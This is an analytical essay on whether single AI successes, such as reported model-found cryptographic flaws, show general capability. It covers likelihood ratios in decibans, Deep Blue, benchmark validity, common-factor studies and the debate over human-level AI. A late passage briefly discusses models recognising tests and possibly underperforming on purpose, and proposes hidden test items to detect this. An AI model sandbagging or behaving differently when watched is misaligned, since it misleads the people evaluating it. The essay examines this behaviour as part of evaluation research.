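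There is good evidence that a weakness exists. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. The NSA had briefed his agency. Eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to switch, even though replacing cryptography across a company is expensive. But these endorsements aren't independent, since several of the people making them had heard about the discovery from the same few sources.

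None of this shows how much of the work the models did. For HAWK and AES, Anthropic published the hours, the costs and a description of the human help, so readers could see that its researchers had kept the models working but contributed almost no cryptography. The December statement says only that researchers found the weaknesses while testing models. A model may have done everything after a few words of encouragement, or an expert may have had the main idea and used a model to work out the details. Outsiders also can't tell whether the attack needed a new mathematical idea or a more thorough use of old ones, as Green concluded about HAWK.

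It is also unclear whether the two discoveries were independent. The joint statement says the companies found weaknesses separately, whereas the New York Times's sources say OpenAI replicated Anthropic's result. Two independent discoveries would suggest that any model at this level can now find such flaws. But a team that already knows a flaw exists has a much easier job, even without being told what it is, because it knows the search is worth continuing. The AES project nearly ended for lack of that knowledge.

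The companies have a sound reason for secrecy, since publishing a practical attack before others have replaced their systems would help criminals and foreign governments. But if the attack is practical, they could prove it without revealing the method, just as Eve could test a sealed unscrambling box without opening it. An outside cryptographer could generate new elliptic-curve keys, send the companies only the public halves and ask them to work out the secret halves. If the attack is too slow to run, the companies can't prove it this way, and outsiders will have to wait until someone publishes the mathematics.

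## From one success to general capability

Finding a flaw in a respected signature scheme is difficult, but that difficulty alone doesn't show whether the model that found it could also plan a school timetable or spot the trap in a tenancy agreement. A success is evidence of general capability only if a generally capable system would be more likely to achieve it than a system without that capability.

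### Putting numbers on a success

The code-breakers at Bletchley Park measured such comparisons in decibans, and their formula works here too:

weight = 10 × log₁₀ (chance of success if generally capable ÷ chance of success if not)

Suppose that "generally capable" means able to do expert work in most fields that need only a computer. The percentages below are illustrative, and other people would choose different ones, but they show which facts about a success matter most:

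| What happened | Chance if generally capable | Chance if not | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine built for one cipher breaks it | 95% | 90% | 0.2 |
| A model not built for cryptanalysis finds a new attack in one attempt | 40% | 2% | 13.0 |
| A model trained on similar attacks finds one | 60% | 30% | 3.0 |
| An expert supplies the main idea and a model completes the attack | 70% | 28% | 4.0 |
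| A company tries a model on 20 ciphers and announces a success | nearly 100% | 33% | 4.8 |

A machine built for one cipher will probably break it whether or not it can do anything else, so its success is almost no evidence of general capability. The success in the second row multiplies the odds that the model is generally capable by 20. Someone who thought the odds were 20 to 1 against would now consider them even, but someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against would still be at 50 to 1 against.

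Success on a task is weaker evidence of general capability if the system was trained on that task, because training gives a narrow system a better chance of succeeding. GPT-4, for example, did best on the shift ciphers that are most common online.

The effect of human help depends on what the helper contributes. An expert's main idea would help a narrow model a great deal. Encouragement might raise the chances of success for both a general and a narrow model by half, to 60% and 3%, which leaves the weight of evidence at 13 decibans. The researcher's messages in Anthropic's AES project were mostly encouragement. They still matter somewhat, because an employer would want a generally capable system to persist without encouragement.

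The last row of the table allows for repeated attempts. A narrow model with a 2% chance on each cipher fails on all 20 with probability 0.98^20, or 67%, so it has a 33% chance of at least one success to announce. If the company also reports the 19 failures, the full record is strong evidence against general capability. Each failure has a weight of 10 × log₁₀(60 ÷ 98), or about −2.1 decibans, and the whole record comes to about −27 decibans. This sum exaggerates the evidence because it treats the attempts as independent, whereas a model that fails on one hard cipher will often fail on the next for the same reason.

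Selective reporting is a practical concern. Anthropic described its attacks on HAWK and AES as the strongest it had found. It also mentioned improvements of less than tenfold to attacks on three other designs, including the hash function SHA-1. It didn't say how many designs its models had attacked without success, and outside cryptographers have since asked for that kind of record.

The table also groups together all models that aren't generally capable, which hides the most plausible rival explanation, that the model is a specialist. It might be excellent at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check its answers during training, and mediocre at most other work. If such a specialist had a 35% chance of finding the attack, against 40% for a generally capable model, the success would favour general capability over specialism by only 0.6 decibans. Breaking a second cipher would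 hardly help to distinguish the two, but giving sound advice about a family quarrel might. Dennett valued the range of subjects that conversation can cover for this reason.

### Deep Blue and the first-step fallacy

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second, using chips designed for chess, and it couldn't do anything except play chess. People had long associated chess with intelligence, and Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls that some hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution.

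Mitchell, a computer scientist, gives this as an example of what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any improvement in a program brings general intelligence nearer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that a monkey that climbed a tree was on its way to the moon. The monkey is slightly closer, but climbing higher trees will never get it there. Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle for AI was common sense.

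IBM's Watson raised the same question in 2011 when it beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* The psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that IBM had designed it for that quiz and that it would probably do badly on reasoning tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) describes his proposal to give computers a new set of intelligence tests written by experts. Programmers could add data and methods to suit the tests at the easier level, but at the harder level the computer had to use the programs it already had. Detterman would consider a machine truly intelligent only if it succeeded at the harder level.

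Mitchell's examples also include GPT-3, which one headline called a step towards general intelligence. That description has held up better than the claims about Deep Blue. Developers extended the same basic method, and later language models could hold conversations, write programs and find attacks on ciphers. The first-step fallacy is therefore a reason to distrust an inference from one success to general capability, but it doesn't show that a particular success isn't a step towards it. To find out whether it is, someone has to test the system, or its successors, on other tasks.

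### What benchmarks measure

The name of a test can make a narrow result seem general. Mitchell notes that a program's high score on the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset, a set of questions about short passages, led to headlines that computers were becoming better than people at reading. The program had answered one type of question about one collection of texts, which programs could sometimes do by using statistical clues.

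Psychologists call the underlying problem one of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Weightlifting has high construct validity as a test of strength. But if contestants must solve a puzzle to reach the weights, their scores will partly measure puzzle-solving.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what their test was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a 4-point lead over another model could easily be luck.

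Bean and colleagues cite the American mathematics exam AIME as an example of a hidden limit. Candidates can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how well it will do on similar problems with larger numbers.

Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total of 190, but all the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. Newer models may ignore the small kiwis, but testers can still check what a good score means by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer.

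Cryptanalysis tests have unusually good construct validity as measures of a model's ability to break ciphers, but very little as measures of general capability.

The labels on broader tests, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", are not always reliable either. In 2021, Deborah Raji and colleagues criticised the use of benchmarks to support claims of general ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, followed up such concerns by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, models should rank more similarly on two reasoning tests than on a reasoning test and a knowledge test. The rankings agreed about as well in both cases.

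A test's format sometimes mattered more than its subject. The rankings from a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from other refusal tests. BBQ, a test meant to detect social bias, includes a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

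These results are a problem for anyone trying to measure reasoning separately from knowledge. They are also what one would expect if both depended heavily on a single general ability, and other researchers have looked for such an ability directly.

### Why scores rise together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ilić and Gignac found an average of 0.73 among 12 tests of 591 language models. They had started with 3,862 models and removed those that were too similar to each other.

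Factor analysis looks for a hidden quantity that could explain such correlations. In the simplest version, each model has one level of general ability, g, and its standardised score on a test is

score = loading × g + a part specific to that test

A test's loading is its correlation with g. If the specific parts of the tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose the correlations are 0.72 between mathematics and reading, 0.63 between mathematics and history, and 0.56 between reading and history. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for reading and 0.7 for history reproduce all three, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that g accounts for, which is 81%, 64% and 49% here, or about 65% on average.

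A single-factor model of twelve tests uses only 12 loadings to account for 66 correlations, so it may not fit. It didn't fit Ilić and Gignac's data well. They got an acceptable fit by adding a second factor for knowledge and reading and allowing extra links between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor then accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. The evidence for a strong general factor is good, but they chose the rest of the structure after other versions had failed. They also had no tests of spatial ability or memory, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger common factor.

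Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Among 77 models, the first sum gave some weight to every test and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, the third mainly programming, and the three together explained about 97%. The researchers also used these sums to predict results on other tasks. From the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. This is better evidence of a useful general ability than the correlations alone, because it concerns a stronger model and a different kind of task.

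The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar pattern on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI also combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve relates a model's index to its expected score, so Epoch AI can compare two models even if the older one was tested on benchmarks that have since become too easy.

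Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension fits 39 benchmarks very well, but that a second remains, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI also warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations between benchmark scores, because the newer model is better at almost everything.

### From many models to one

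These studies show that language models that are good at one thing are usually good at others, which is a reason to take a model's success at one task more seriously than Deep Blue's success at chess. A mathematics test had the highest loading in Ilić and Gignac's study, at 0.96, which is encouraging for code-breaking in particular. But Ruan and colleagues found additional variation specific to mathematics and programming, and skill at breaking ciphers probably depends on that too.

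Even a strong correlation allows many exceptions. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above average on one test, which puts it in about the top 2%. With a correlation of 0.73, its expected score on another test is 2 × 0.73, or about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The typical error of this prediction is √(1 − 0.73²), or about 0.7 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one such model in six will score less than 0.8 standard deviations above average on the second test, which is at best good but not exceptional. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, for example, tied on ARC-AGI-1 but were far apart on ARC-AGI-3.

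Correlations also compare models only with each other, so they can't show whether any of them is good enough. A model can rank first on a task that every model in the group does badly. If every model fails completely, the task doesn't affect the correlations, because there are no differences to compare. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, and correlations among their other scores would not have revealed that.

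The cause of the correlation also matters. Rich schools may do better than poor ones at both rugby and music, but a school that hires a brilliant rugby coach won't get a better orchestra. Similarly, language models may improve at many tasks together because their developers use more computing power and more varied training text. Ruan and colleagues found that general scores rose steadily with computing power within each family of models. If a developer trains one model intensively on ciphers, the model's success at breaking them is no longer a good guide to its other abilities, even though the two went together in earlier models.

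### The claim that human-level intelligence is here

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments with Jones.) They based their argument on many kinds of success taken together. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they wrote that people infer each other's intelligence from behaviour, and that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates".

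Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues considered. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, as in the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which they did not require because few people achieve it. They concluded that the best language models had reached the first two levels. As Chen put it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

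They also rejected several common requirements. They argued that a machine needn't be perfect or able to do everything, since no person is. A model that acts only when asked could still be intelligent, just as the Oracle of Delphi could give intelligent answers without ever setting itself a goal. Nor does a machine need a body, they argued, since people would recognise the intelligence of an alien who communicated only by radio.

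Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, noticed a difficulty with the last answer. Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so an alien that talked to us by radio could be highly intelligent without meeting the definition. The objection seems right, but limiting the claim to work that people can do through a computer would answer it.

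The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a deeper objection in the same discussion. He argued that inferring intelligence from behaviour requires using all the available information, including how the system came about. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a shop, unless you know the shop is full of convincing fakes. The same exam result can be worth a different number of decibans for a person and a model. Hardly anyone can memorise enough law to pass a bar exam without understanding some of it, but a model may have seen thousands of similar questions.

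Maudlin is right that Chen and colleagues can't simply apply to machines the standards people use for each other. But he went further and said he would never attribute intelligence based on outputs alone, because Block's lookup table could produce the same outputs. That is a reasonable position on what "intelligent" means, but it is less relevant to what a model can do, because repeated success at varied new tasks is evidence of general capability however the model works inside.

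In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected that Chen and colleagues had confused high scores with flexible, reliable ability. They described a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. A test that recorded only the verdicts would miss this difference, which would matter to anyone relying on the models for news.

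Some of their other evidence has dated quickly. They played down AI solutions to mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, partly because some of the problems were obscure. By July 2026, as Anthropic noted, OpenAI's researchers had used a model to settle the unit distance conjecture, a particularly hard Erdős problem, and Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture. Such results make it hard to argue that the models only do well on familiar tests. But they don't resolve the complaint about reliability, because a model can solve one famous problem without knowing when it is wrong about others.

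*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post published a few days after the comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities rather than a single thing, so a model may have it in one sense but not in another. This seems the most useful reply to Chen and colleagues. The common-factor studies show that many of these abilities rise together in language models, but a model with a high overall level can still have serious gaps, and people who agree about all of a model's abilities may still disagree about whether to call them human-level.

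### When a failure misleads

People also draw hasty conclusions from failures. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may make a grammatical mistake without having forgotten the grammar. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction.

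Test conditions can hide what a model can do. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a structured format, which may itself be difficult for a model. Desai and colleagues found a related problem when comparing their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier benchmark study. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten tests, but only 0.25 on four that required free-form answers to match a set label exactly. They thought this was probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples first. Only three models appeared in both studies, so this is weak evidence, but the explanation would be easy to check by running the tests with and without worked examples.

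Time limits cause similar errors. Claude Mythos 5 broke more schemes when it had longer to work. Suppose that with enough time a capable model has a 40% chance of breaking a cipher and a less capable one has a 2% chance, as in the earlier example. A failure is then 2.1 decibans of evidence against the model being capable. If a time limit reduces those chances to 5% and 1%, a failure provides almost no evidence, only 0.2 decibans.

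A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 5 once ignored a file it was allowed to use because it thought the file was a leaked solution. A model that deliberately did badly on a test would be a more serious problem, because its low score would look like a lack of ability. A model might instead take more care in a test than in ordinary work. Testers can look for both by hiding some test questions among ordinary tasks and comparing the results.

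These explanations can become excuses, because someone can always say that a better prompt or another day of computing would have led to success. The claim deserves attention if someone tests it and the model succeeds, as happened when Anthropic's researcher told Claude to keep working on AES. If the model still fails after testers have removed the likely obstacles, lack of ability becomes the better explanation. The best models' failures on the harder AIMer problems may be an example.

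How much a failure matters also depends on the claim being tested. Most educated adults could never find an attack on HAWK, and we don't consider them less generally capable for it. If a model can find one but repeatedly fails, under generous conditions, to book a train or notice that a customer has changed their mind, we have much better reason to doubt that it is generally capable.
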